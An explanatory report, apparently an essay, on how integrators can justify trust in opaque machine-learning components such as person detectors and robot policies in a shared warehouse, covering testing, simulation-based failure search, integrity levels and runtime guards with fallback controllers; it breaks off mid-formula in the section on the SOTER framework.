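# Justified trust in black-box AI components for safety-critical robots

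## Black-box AI components in robots and what justified trust in them means

Firms that build robots increasingly buy the software that computes how a robot responds to its surroundings. The software is based on machine learning, which means that engineers train it on examples instead of writing it rule by rule. The seller does not show how it made the program, so the program is a black-box component. Its user can supply inputs and observe outputs but cannot inspect the code, the training data or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the program's behaviour). The supplier is the organisation that develops and delivers the component. The integrator is the organisation that builds it into a robot or a robot installation and is responsible for the safety of the whole.

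A robot arm can break someone's wrist, whereas an opaque program that recommends books can only lose its owner a sale. The integrator and the people who work beside the arm therefore need good reasons to rely on software whose inner workings they can't inspect.

For a long time, a fence between people and a robot was enough reason to trust the robot. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around five million and notes that most deployed robots still do one repetitive job, such as spraying cars. People can stay out of the way of these machines. Newer robots are meant to move among people, and they depend far more on learned software.

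### Who supplies what

A person detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns the position of each person in it, usually with a confidence score. A planner turns a goal, such as "tidy this room", into a series of steps. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. An integrator can buy each of these from a different firm.

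Google DeepMind released a planner and two vision-language-action models in July 2026. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), the planner works out the steps, passes the movements to the vision-language-action model and tracks progress until the task is done. Developers can reach the planner over the network, but only early-access partners get the models that move the robot. One of these models runs on the robot's own computer, for sites without a dependable connection. Google does not make the robots. Its hardware partners include Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (2026).

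Some suppliers keep the model on their own premises. Physical Intelligence, which trains models for other firms' robots, announced such a service in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). The customer uploads data, starts a fine-tuning run (further training that adapts a general model to a particular task) on computers that the supplier manages, and queries the result through a hosted gateway. The company says it can update the underlying models rapidly. This is good for capability but complicates testing, because the version a customer tested may since have been replaced. Models that customers install themselves are also superseded quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the successor to Google DeepMind's July release on 10 November, a little over three months later.

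Even a general-purpose model may control a robot. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows one controlling a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. The same model also controls a simple arm with a short list of commands (grasp, place, move until contact) to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it.

### A warehouse robot

The example from here on is an invented robot, an arm on a mobile base that drives through a warehouse, takes goods from shelves and packs them into boxes while people walk the same aisles. The base, arm, brakes and laser scanner are conventional products. The scanner sweeps a flat plane just above the floor, so it detects legs near the base but misses a hand or head that enters the arm's path higher up. To cover that gap, the integrator has bought a person detector from one supplier. The robot should slow down or stop whenever the detector reports someone too close.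 A vision-language-action model from another supplier moves the arm. Neither supplier lets the integrator inspect its product.

Real robots come close to this. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Ultra, which makes industrial robots that pack real customer orders using the π0.6 model. One robot worked a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy, and a remote team steps in when the model fails. However, Ultra's robots fit into existing workstations and do not share aisles with people.

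### Two kinds of opacity

The inside of a bought component stays hidden for two unrelated reasons that are easily confused. The first is secrecy, where the supplier declines to share its files because rivals could copy what took years and a great deal of money to make. The second is inexplicability, where even the supplier, with every file, cannot fully explain why the network produces the output it does. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces this second problem to how learned systems are developed. Developers arrive at the behaviour experimentally, over a large but limited set of training examples, and nobody writes down a design that a reviewer could check.

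Physical Intelligence's models show that a component can be opaque without being secret. In February 2025 the company released the code and weights of π0, its first general model. Anyone can now inspect the weights, but no one can tell from them why a gripper closes a centimetre short of the cup. The company's newest models, which customers use through the hosted service, are both opaque and secret. Conversely, a conventional motor-control library sold without its source code is secret, but an engineer who obtained the source could follow it line by line.

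A contract, an inspector or a law can end a supplier's secrecy, but an integrator with access to everything the supplier holds would still lack an explanation of the network, which only research can provide. Access would still be useful, because many causes of failure lie in the data rather than the weights. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several. People draw and label a box around each object in each training image, and a missing or badly placed box damages performance. Learned systems also make more mistakes in uncommon situations, and they can come to rely on accidental cues. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. An integrator with the detector's training images could look for similar accidental cues relevant to a warehouse without understanding the network's weights.

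### Bought-in software before machine learning

Vendor secrecy is an old problem. In the 1990s many buyers took to commercial off-the-shelf software, which vendors sell ready-made, because it saved the time and cost of custom development. Some of it was used in machines that could hurt people. Safety engineers use the term "software of unknown pedigree", or SOUP, for a program whose development process or safety-related properties lack adequate documentation. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, uses "provenance" instead of "pedigree" and applies the term both to generally available software that was not developed for a medical device and to older programs without proper development records. Off-the-shelf software is not always SOUP, since some vendors document their development process and their products' fault history.

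Engineers allowed such software but set conditions on its use. Under the medical standard, a manufacturer must identify each item of SOUP and record its configuration. For riskier classes of device, it must also specify what the item has to do, document the hardware and software the item needs, and evaluate the item's known defects. Common practice adds a review of the vendor's process, automated code analysis, and measures that insulate the machine's safety-related parts from anything the bought software might do.

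Bloomfield and Rushby consider their approach to AI very similar to these older methods. Insulation carries over well to AI, but the other methods do so unevenly, because a neural network's mistakes cannot be listed as separate bugs and traced to particular lines of code. The National Academies warn that traditional code verification may not be sufficient for learned components. Configuration records are also less useful when the supplier hosts the model and can replace it.

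### Four kinds of access

How much of a component stays hidden varies from one purchase to the next. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access for outside auditors of AI systems, and these categories apply equally well to an integrator.

| Access | What it allows | With the warehouse person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Designing inputs, querying the system, analysing the outputs | Feed it images of people crouching behind pallets and count the misses |
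| Grey-box | Limited internal information, such as some neuron activations or output probabilities | Record how some internal signals change as the lights dim |
| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Calculate which small change to an image makes a person vanish from the output |
| Outside-the-box | Information about development and deployment: methods, source code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Check whether the training images include people in reflective vests |

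(Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes for a given input. Gradients measure how much the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly.)

Black-, grey- and white-box access form a scale, but outside-the-box access is independent of it. An integrator may have a detector's full training records without access to its weights, or have all the weights but know little about the data. For example, Physical Intelligence lists model weights, example code and fine-tuning code among the contents of its public π0 release, but no training data.

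Hosted models don't fit neatly into this scheme. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as requiring either white-box access or "de facto white-box access", which lets users run any process on a model but not copy its parameters. A customer of the Physical Intelligence service can only fine-tune and query the model, so "grey-box" is probably the fairest label. For the integrator's purposes, the model is still a black-box component, because the customer can change its behaviour but cannot inspect what changed. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit.

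### Trust, trustworthiness and failure

Trust is something people place in a component, while a component is trustworthy if it will do what they rely on it to do. Either can exist without the other. A packer who has worked beside a robot arm for a year without incident may trust its person detector even though it misses anyone who kneels, and a cautious integrator may turn down an excellent detector.

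Justified trust is reliance on a component for a stated task and setting, to the degree that the evidence supports. The setting matters as much as the degree. Engineers call the stated conditions in which a component is meant to work (place, light, speed, people, objects) its operating domain, and tests on upright adults in a bright aisle justify little reliance in a dim loading bay. Bloomfield and Rushby have much the same idea in mind when they define assurance as the process of justifying claims that a system will do certain harm very rarely or never, so that it is rational to believe them. (The vocabulary is unsettled. Engineers of dependable systems use "trustworthiness" as a synonym for dependability, while AI researchers tend to use it for the means of making a system safe.)

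In the standard terminology that Bloomfield and Rushby follow, a failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour, a fault is its cause, and an error is the incorrect internal state in between. Suppose annotators introduced a fault by leaving kneeling people unlabelled in the detector's training images. When a packer kneels, the network computes a low score for the part of the image where she is, which is an error, and the detector reports an empty aisle, which is a failure. For the robot as a whole, the detector's failure is only a fault, and it does not become a system failure if the laser scanner registers the packer's legs and the brakes engage.

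A system can also fail while every component works correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the crashes of Air France 447 and of the Boeing 737 with MCAS flight-control software as examples of system failure, alone or in combination with a component fault. In the warehouse, the vision-language-action model might lift a tall carton, as instructed, and the carton might block the camera. The detector would then accurately report that no person appears in the image, and the arm could swing into someone standing behind the carton. Each supplier could show that its product met its specification, and the integrator would have to answer for the accident. Bloomfield and Rushby still concentrate on component failures, because they consider current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of them.

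### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function is a function whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes near. In the warehouse robot, stopping depends on the camera, the detector, the logic that compares distances, and the brakes. Packing, where a failure might mean the loss of a dropped jar, is not a safety function as long as these parts stop the arm's most dangerous movements.

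Engineers identify the hazards of a machine, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and then set a target for every safety function that has to control one of them. The target is an integrity level, a grade for how rarely the function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849, which covers machinery, has performance levels (PL). For functions that work continuously or that the machine calls on often, they line up like this:

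| Dangerous failures | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| Between one in 100,000 hours and one in a million hours | SIL 1 | PL b and PL c |
| Between one in a million hours and one in ten million hours | SIL 2 | PL d |
| Between one in ten million hours and one in 100 million hours | SIL 3 | PL e |

SIL 2 and PL d are the usual targets for stopping an industrial robot. The lax end of SIL 2 corresponds to an average of one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of non-stop work by one robot. For a fleet, the expected number of dangerous failures is the hourly rate times the total hours the robots work. A thousand robots that each work 5,000 hours a year accumulate five million hours, so their owner should expect five dangerous failures a year at the lax end of SIL 2 and one every two years at the strict end. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way when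 the stop fails.

Suppliers of robot models usually publish task success rates rather than rates of dangerous failure. According to The Next Web, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in tying a bin bag 44 per cent of the time. Rachman and colleagues point out that even a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Over a twenty-hour day, that is 500 movements an hour, so one dangerous failure in a million hours would be one in 500 million movements. Most of the 100 daily mistakes would be harmless, so the robot's overall error rate is not comparable with its dangerous failure rate. An integrator can therefore learn almost nothing from a task success rate about whether a safety function meets its required level.

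These levels are also hard to apply to a learned detector. The hourly rates were devised for hardware that breaks at random. Conventional software does not wear out, so the standards instead prescribe how developers must specify, write and check it. Neither approach fits well when a detector misses kneeling people, because nothing has broken and the developers never wrote the rule that leads to the miss.

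Learned components are moving towards safety functions anyway. Parada writes that Google DeepMind's planner can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, which she calls a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. Her announcement includes no rate of dangerous failure per hour. Rates as low as those in the table are very hard to demonstrate by testing alone.

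The warehouse integrator needs grounds for believing that a stop that depends on a bought detector will fail less than once in a million hours. Engineers and researchers disagree about where those grounds should come from. Some would judge the component by its behaviour and rely on it only as far as its record in tests, simulation and operation supports. Others, including Bloomfield and Rushby, would trust it as little as possible and confine it with a simpler safety layer that engineers understand and can verify. A third group, drawing on Casper and colleagues' argument about audits, would demand evidence from inside the supplier's development before relying on the component at all.

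## The case for judging a component by its behaviour

The warehouse integrator cannot look inside the person detector, but can run the detector any number of times. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability (the ability to understand a model's internal logic) is neither necessary nor sufficient.

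Shen treats an AI system as a tool, a function that turns input data into output data. When people judge whether to trust a colleague, they consider the colleague's motives as well as their competence. A function has no motives, so judging whether to trust it only requires predicting its outputs. It always produces the same output for the same input, including any random seed. Knowing its internals helps only if this improves the predictions, and anyone who can run the model can observe its outputs directly.

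The claim that interpretability is not sufficient comes from software practice. Programmers may trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one as well. For some programs, the only way to answer certain questions about behaviour is to run them. Regulators likewise want trials of a drug even when there is a good theory of how it works. Shen allows that inspection alone can be enough when both the model and its task are simple, but a neural network that has to find people in a cluttered aisle does not meet that condition.

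People already rely on many devices they don't understand. Shen mentions heart patients, who gradually learn to trust a new pacemaker by checking their pulse by hand, and doctors, who use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. These precedents are weaker than they look. The patient doesn't understand the pacemaker, but its manufacturer has the design and had to satisfy a regulator before selling it. Shen's example of chess experts is closer to a neural network, because people bet on them based on their past results without being able to follow their reasoning.

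Explanations also have drawbacks. An explanation of a neural network is usually a simplified account of it, and Shen quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that such an account must be wrong somewhere, because a fully accurate one would be the network itself. Suppose a supplier provides a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the detector, and it highlights the packer's torso. The integrator now has to find out whether the heat map is accurate, as well as whether the detector can be trusted. Explanations can also make people too confident. In experiments that Shen cites, people relied more on transparent models than on black-box ones even when the transparent models performed worse, and they were less able to correct the transparent models' mistakes.

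### Trust contracts and behaviour certificates

Shen gives a precise form, the trust contract, to the task and setting on which justified trust depends. A contract consists of the distribution of data that the model will face, the tasks it must perform on those data, and a test that classes its performance as a success or a failure. For the warehouse detector, the contract might look like this (the figures are only illustrative):

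| Part of the contract | Warehouse person detector |
|---|---|
| Data distribution | Camera images from the aisles during working shifts, in dim and bright light, of people who stand, kneel, crouch behind pallets or reach down from ladders, in dark clothes, pale clothes and reflective vests |
| Tasks | Report anyone within two metres of the arm within a fifth of a second, and report nobody when nobody is there |
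| Success test | Misses in no more than 1 per cent of encounters for every posture and type of clothing, and less than one false stop an hour |

The limit on false stops matters because a detector that always reported a person would never miss anyone, and the robot would never move.

Shen calls the evidence for meeting a contract a behaviour certificate. Each certificate pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about behaviour. The evidence might be that the detector missed three people in 600 staged encounters with kneeling packers, and the conclusion that it will miss roughly one kneeling packer in 200 in this warehouse. Trustworthiness is then the probability that the component will meet the contract, given all the certificates to hand:

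$$P\big(S(f, T, D) = 1 \mid B\big)$$

Here $f$ is the component, $D$ the data distribution, $T$ the tasks, $S$ the success test (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $B$ the set of certificates. The probability is partly subjective, so two engineers who hold different certificates can reasonably give different figures for the same detector. The probability also applies to only one contract.

Shen suggests scoring each certificate from one to five for correctness, relevance to the contract and understandability. A mathematical proof about a network may score very high for correctness and very low for relevance. The evidence for early medical models had the opposite fault, since testing on one hospital's data did not support the developers' conclusion that the models would work at another.

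Some certificates come from the supplier. If the supplier trained the detector on rotated copies of its images, for example, that is evidence that the detector will still work when the camera is tilted. Under Shen's argument, such evidence counts, but for less than direct measurement on data from the contract, because measurement lets the integrator estimate the quantity of interest instead of inferring it from something else.

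### Evidence about the actual model

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reach a similar position by asking what access an auditor needs. Only access to the trained model provides evidence about the system people will use, because the same training data, training procedure or architecture without its weights can lead to many different models, which may differ in accuracy and robustness. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, which they compare to the ability to crash-test a car.

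This argument supports access to the trained model in any form, including its weights. The reasons for making black-box access the minimum are practical. It lets the supplier keep its trade secrets, and the same test works on any supplier's product, including redesigned versions. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box access will not always be enough, so they are closer to Casper and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest.

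An audit can be treated as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. A supplier gains by disclosing as little as possible if the auditor presumes that the component complies, but has a reason to provide evidence if the auditor presumes that it does not.

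The detector missed three of 600 encounters, an observed miss rate of 0.5 per cent, which is half the contract's limit. But a detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1 per cent would do this well or better about 15 per cent of the time, too often to rule out that rate at the customary 5 per cent threshold. On the same data, an integrator would accept the detector if they presumed that it complies, but would have to reject it or keep testing if they presumed that it falls short. For a function that stops a robot arm near people, the sensible presumption is that the detector falls short.

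### Testing the warehouse detector

Once the contract is written, the integrator has to sample the operating domain. Recordings of ordinary shifts would consist mostly of upright people. Suppose that 95 per cent of encounters involve upright people and 5 per cent involve kneeling people, and that the detector misses 0.1 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.1 per cent. An integrator who saw only that figure would not know that the detector misses one kneeling person in five. The integrator should instead stage a set number of encounters for each combination of posture, clothing and light, and report each result separately. It should average the results, weighted by how often each combination occurs, only if it needs an overall rate.

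A study of car braking systems shows how much these combinations can matter. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 cars as they approached an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road at 40 kilometres an hour. They dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in black with a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips placed to show the movement of the body, and they lit the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The tests required no access to the braking software. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2 per cent of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84 per cent and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all for the mannequin in reflective strips, although such strips help human drivers to recognise a pedestrian. An integrator who planned to put packers in reflective clothing would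 want to test the detector with it first.

The trials should be blind. The people who stage the encounters should not know which candidate detector is running, and whoever labels the recordings should not see the detectors' outputs. An arm model needs fresh trials, because each movement of the arm changes what the camera records next. Detectors are easier to compare, because the integrator can run them all on the same recording. But Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates basic statistical guarantees, so the final acceptance test needs encounters that played no part in choosing or adjusting the detector.

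Finally, the integrator should report an interval alongside the miss rate. If every miss rate seemed equally likely before testing, three misses in 600 encounters give a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. The integrator has to count encounters, not video frames. Six hundred encounters might yield tens of thousands of frames, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so counting each as a separate trial would make the interval far too narrow. Even 600 encounters without a miss would be far too little evidence to show a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours.

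### Searching simulation for failures

Staged trials measure only the failures that someone thought to stage. Engineers can find others by connecting the component to a simulated warehouse and running a program that searches for failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues distinguish three tasks in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). Falsification looks for any disturbance in the environment that makes the system violate a safety property. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable such disturbance. Failure-probability estimation estimates how often violations will occur. All three require only the ability to run the system.

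For the warehouse robot, a search would go roughly like this:

1. The engineers state a safety property precisely, for instance that the arm never moves faster than 25 centimetres a second while a person is within half a metre of it.
2. They choose what the search may vary, such as the brightness of the lamps, the position of the pallets and the packer's path, and estimate how probable each variation is in the real warehouse.
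3. They define a cost that falls as a run becomes more dangerous. One candidate is the smallest distance between the packer and the fast-moving arm.
4. An algorithm runs the simulation, notes the cost and picks new variations that should lower it. It continues until the robot violates the property or the computing budget runs out.

Scoring each run by how close it came to failure saves a great deal of computing. When failures are rare, a random search may never find one, but a search guided by these scores can use a run in which the arm narrowly misses the packer to choose where to look next.

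Plain falsification can return absurd scenarios, such as a packer in black who sprints backwards out of a dark corner just as two lamps fail. To look for likely failures instead, Corso and colleagues describe a cost that changes once the search has found a violation. If $x$ is a sequence of disturbances, $c(x)$ its cost, $p(x)$ its probability and $\epsilon$ the threshold below which the property fails, the new cost is

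$$c'(x) = \begin{cases} c(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \epsilon \\ -p(x) & \text{if } c(x) < \epsilon \end{cases}$$

Until the algorithm finds a failure, it lowers the cost by making the situation more dangerous. After that, it can lower the cost only by finding a more probable failure. Adaptive stress testing pursues the same goal with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. According to *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020), the method treats the disturbances as a series of decisions and looks for the most likely failures under a given probability model. In the warehouse, it might find a failure in which a packer kneels to read a label beside a half-empty pallet. The integrator can then stage that scene in a real aisle.

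The share of simulated runs that end in failure is not a failure rate, because the search targets dangerous situations. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run. If kneeling packers are ten times as common in the simulation as in the warehouse, each failure involving one counts as a tenth of a failure. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence. Corso and colleagues write that confidence grows with more sampling, but proving the absence of failures may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

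A much simpler search can also be useful. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) first tested a conventionally scripted pick-and-place program in 20,000 simulated attempts, spread evenly over conditions such as object weight and the number of obstacles. Half used a Franka arm. Kim then ran 10,000 more attempts with the Franka in conditions where it had succeeded 30 to 70 per cent of the time, because that is where success gives way to failure. Both stages together took less than 14 hours on one workstation. The second stage only modestly improved a model that predicts failures, raising its score from 0.754 to 0.780 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

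In the same work, Kim fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, and tested the same version in two simulators. It succeeded in 97.65 per cent of attempts on a standard academic benchmark in one simulator and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in the other. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator. But all seven vision-language-action models that Kim tried scored zero on those scenarios, which include ordinary conditions as well as hostile ones, so the cause could also be a fault in how the test setup connected the models to the simulated robot. Either way, an integrator should not rely on a simulator's results until trials in the real aisle confirm them.

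### Controlled trials of robot policies

The model that moves the arm is harder to test than the detector, because every real trial needs a robot and someone to reset the scene. Roboticists call this model a policy, since it determines what the robot does in each situation. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) set out to test policies more rigorously than is usual. The team compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks with policies trained on a single task. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation, it generally ran 200 for each combination.

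The evaluators did not know which policy was controlling the robot. They ran every policy from the same starting scene, in random order, before moving on to the next scene. They reset the objects by matching the live camera view to an overlaid reference image. They scored each run by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27 per cent of the nearly 2,700 runs on record, which included some from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original scorers about success in 2.31 per cent of cases. That much disagreement is tolerable for policies that succeed about half the time, but an integrator who has to verify a 1 per cent limit would need much more accurate scoring.

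Fifty trials also leave wide uncertainty about a policy's true success rate. With the uniform prior that the Toyota team used, 45 successes in 50 would be consistent with a true rate of about 79 to 96 per cent. The trials could still show that pretrained policies fine-tuned for a task did better overall than single-task policies. The fine-tuned policies were significantly better on three of the 16 simulated tasks that had featured in pretraining under normal conditions, and on ten when the team altered the conditions.

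The tests also revealed a failure nobody was looking for. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs with the fine-tuned policy. After the evaluation, the Toyota team discovered an error in its processing of the pretraining data. The scores do not identify this kind of error, but they remain valid measurements of the policies the team built, which is the advantage Cen and Alur see in testing the trained model.

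Suppliers can enter proprietary models in such tests without sharing the weights, because the models can run on remote servers. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks and compared two unidentified, remotely hosted policies at a time. They made 612 comparisons among seven policies. To obtain a reference ranking, they also scored the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks.

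The largest evaluation so far supports writing a separate contract for each robot and task. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, in September and October 2026. None of the eight AI systems succeeded in more than 13 per cent of its attempts in any category of task. Fine-tuning policies on 100 demonstrations of a specific task gave far better results, and one policy, π0.5, averaged 93.6 per cent success over five tasks on a two-armed robot. Yet no policy completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid, and another policy opened a drawer in every trial with a Franka arm but never put a marker in a holder with the same arm. Agreement between the rankings on different robots was only 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1.

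A warehouse integrator therefore can't treat a policy's published ranking as evidence about its own arm. These evaluations also don't measure the risk to people. Nguyen and colleagues stopped two series of trials for safety reasons, one of them after a single attempt, and scored the remaining trials as zero. An unsafe policy can therefore receive the same score as a clumsy one. An integrator would need a safety contract for the arm that requires dangerous movements to be counted separately from failed tasks.

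### What the argument takes for granted

The method depends on a contract that someone can write down. Shen admits that some requirements, such as ethical ones, are hard to express as something a computer can measure, and recommends working harder at expressing them. Physical safety is easier to measure, but a contract can still easily leave something out. If nobody at the integrator thinks of a packer lying collapsed on the floor, neither the staged trials nor the simulated search will include that posture.

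Shen grants that interpretability has a real advantage, because someone who examines how a model works can notice a problem without first defining it, and may need little or no test data. Shen's example is an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict that the classifier will do badly on sauce without a spoon. Such findings are good evidence of where a model will fail but much weaker evidence that it will succeed, so Shen still wants tests to show that it will.

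The sample must also represent the conditions of use, because a distribution shift can make even a carefully obtained certificate irrelevant. The integrator must be able to run the component at will. Shen assigns a lower level of access to a closed model behind a web service that limits queries, and the argument for sufficiency no longer applies at that level.

Black-box tests also leave causes unexplained. Cen and Alur concede that such an audit does not necessarily show how to correct a problem and cannot establish whether the developers followed good practice. The braking tests exposed a dangerous failure that the cars' owners could hardly have suspected, but Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that it was not clear why the Honda and Mazda systems struggled with reflective strips, or how many other systems might have the same problem. An integrator who found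 this fault in a person detector without knowing its cause could ban the strips from the warehouse, but would have to test every other garment individually.

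## The case for confining a component with a trusted safety layer

An integrator who cannot find out why a detector misses people wearing reflective strips can still build the robot so that a miss injures nobody. A small controller that stops the arm at the edge of a permitted space will work however good or bad the software that moves the arm is. The integrator has to understand the small controller thoroughly but can treat the bought software as a black box.

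### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised 2025) call this approach the dependability perspective. Engineers can protect people from faulty software by keeping faults out, by catching errors before they become failures, or by making failures end safely, as when a defective train comes to a halt. Makers of flight-control software rely mainly on keeping faults out, which requires a near-complete understanding of how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand machine learning that well, so they assume that the AI will fail and surround it with simpler components that they call guards. A guard is a runtime monitor (a mechanism that checks a component's inputs, outputs or effects while the robot works) that can intervene.

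Under the trustworthiness perspective, by contrast, developers try to establish that the AI component itself behaves well, through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and testing. In a recent survey, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) judge AI systems on safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that such work often fails to assess realistically what harm a failure could do and how confident we need to be that it won't happen.

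Most real projects would mix the two. Al-Refai and colleagues accept runtime monitors and fallback policies as evidence of safety, although they found too little use of runtime monitoring in all four engineering fields they surveyed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of projects, ordered by how much each project's safety case relies on the AI. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.) At the pure dependability end, the safety case doesn't rely on the AI at all, so it would still hold if the AI issued the worst possible command at every moment.

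Confining a black-box component with a trusted safety layer suits buyers because they need very little from the supplier to argue that the robot is safe. But the safety layer must be correct and have enough information about the robot's surroundings to recognise danger.

### What a guard needs to know

Some guards need very little information. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a particular block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can confine many robots in a similar "virtual cage". In the warehouse, sensors in the arm's joints measure its position, so a simple controller could keep the arm within a box-shaped space above the base without detecting people.

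The cage protects only people who stay outside it. To protect a packer who reaches in to straighten a carton, a guard needs her position. The laser scanner can locate her legs but not her hand. If the guard took her position from the bought detector, it would miss her whenever the detector did, however carefully engineers had verified the guard's own code.

An integrator can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the job. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track instead of sharing a road, so it would not need sophisticated perception. The warehouse could close an aisle while the robot works there. These robots were supposed to make such separation from people unnecessary, but it may be acceptable in an aisle that people rarely use.

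### How much room the robot needs

Where people and the robot share an aisle, the guard must stop the robot in time. Suppose the robot and a packer move straight towards each other, each at 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. The robot needs 0.3 seconds to detect the packer and apply the brakes, which then slow it by 2 metres a second every second.

During the reaction time, the robot covers 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 metres. Braking takes 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 seconds and a further 1.6² / (2 × 2) = 0.64 metres, so the robot travels 1.12 metres in all. The packer, who may be looking at a label, keeps walking for the whole 1.1 seconds and covers 1.76 metres. The robot must therefore begin to react when they are at least 2.88 metres apart. In general, the distance is

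$$S = v_p\left(t_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}$$

where $v_p$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking rate. The integrator then adds a margin for sensor error. If the scanner can overestimate a distance by 10 centimetres, the threshold has to rise to 2.98 metres.

Slowing the robot down helps a good deal, though with diminishing returns, because the person's share of the distance shrinks less than the robot's:

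| Robot's speed | Robot travels | Person travels | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 1.12 m | 1.76 m | 2.88 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.55 m | 1.28 m | 1.83 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.21 m | 0.88 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.09 m | 0.68 m | 0.77 m |

A separation rule can easily leave out the distance a person walks while the robot is stopping. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), a hazard analysis of an autonomous mobile robot, requires the robot to stay farther from any person than its braking distance. It also limits the robot to 1 metre a second within two metres of a person and to half that speed within one metre. A robot with the warehouse robot's brakes could travel at 1 metre a second with a packer 1.2 metres away and still obey these rules, but if she kept walking towards it, she would reach it before it stopped.

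The calculation is attractive because it needs no information about the detector or the arm's software, but it does depend on an assumption about how fast people move. If the packer ran at 3 metres a second, the robot would need 4.42 metres, and a guard set to 2.88 metres would act too late even if its code were correct.

### Handing control to a fallback

An emergency stop is the simplest form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control from an untrusted component to a simpler fallback controller before the robot becomes unsafe. The fallback controller then brings the robot to a safe state. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which aircraft engineers have used for years. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a verified fallback controller, and a verified decision module that chooses between them.

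Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, turned this design into a programming framework for robots. A programmer supplies the two controllers and a definition of safety, and the framework generates the decision module. It works like this:

1. The untrusted controller moves the robot.
2. At a fixed interval, $\Delta$, the decision module reads the robot's state, such as its position and speed.
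3. The module works out every state that the robot could reach within the next two intervals under any commands at all, including the worst ones.
4. If any of those states is unsafe, the fallback controller takes over.
5. The fallback controller steers the robot into a smaller set of especially safe states, and the decision module then gives control back.

If $s$ is the current state, the fallback takes over when

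$$\text{Reach}(s, *, 2\Delta) \not\subseteq \phi_{\text{safe}}$$

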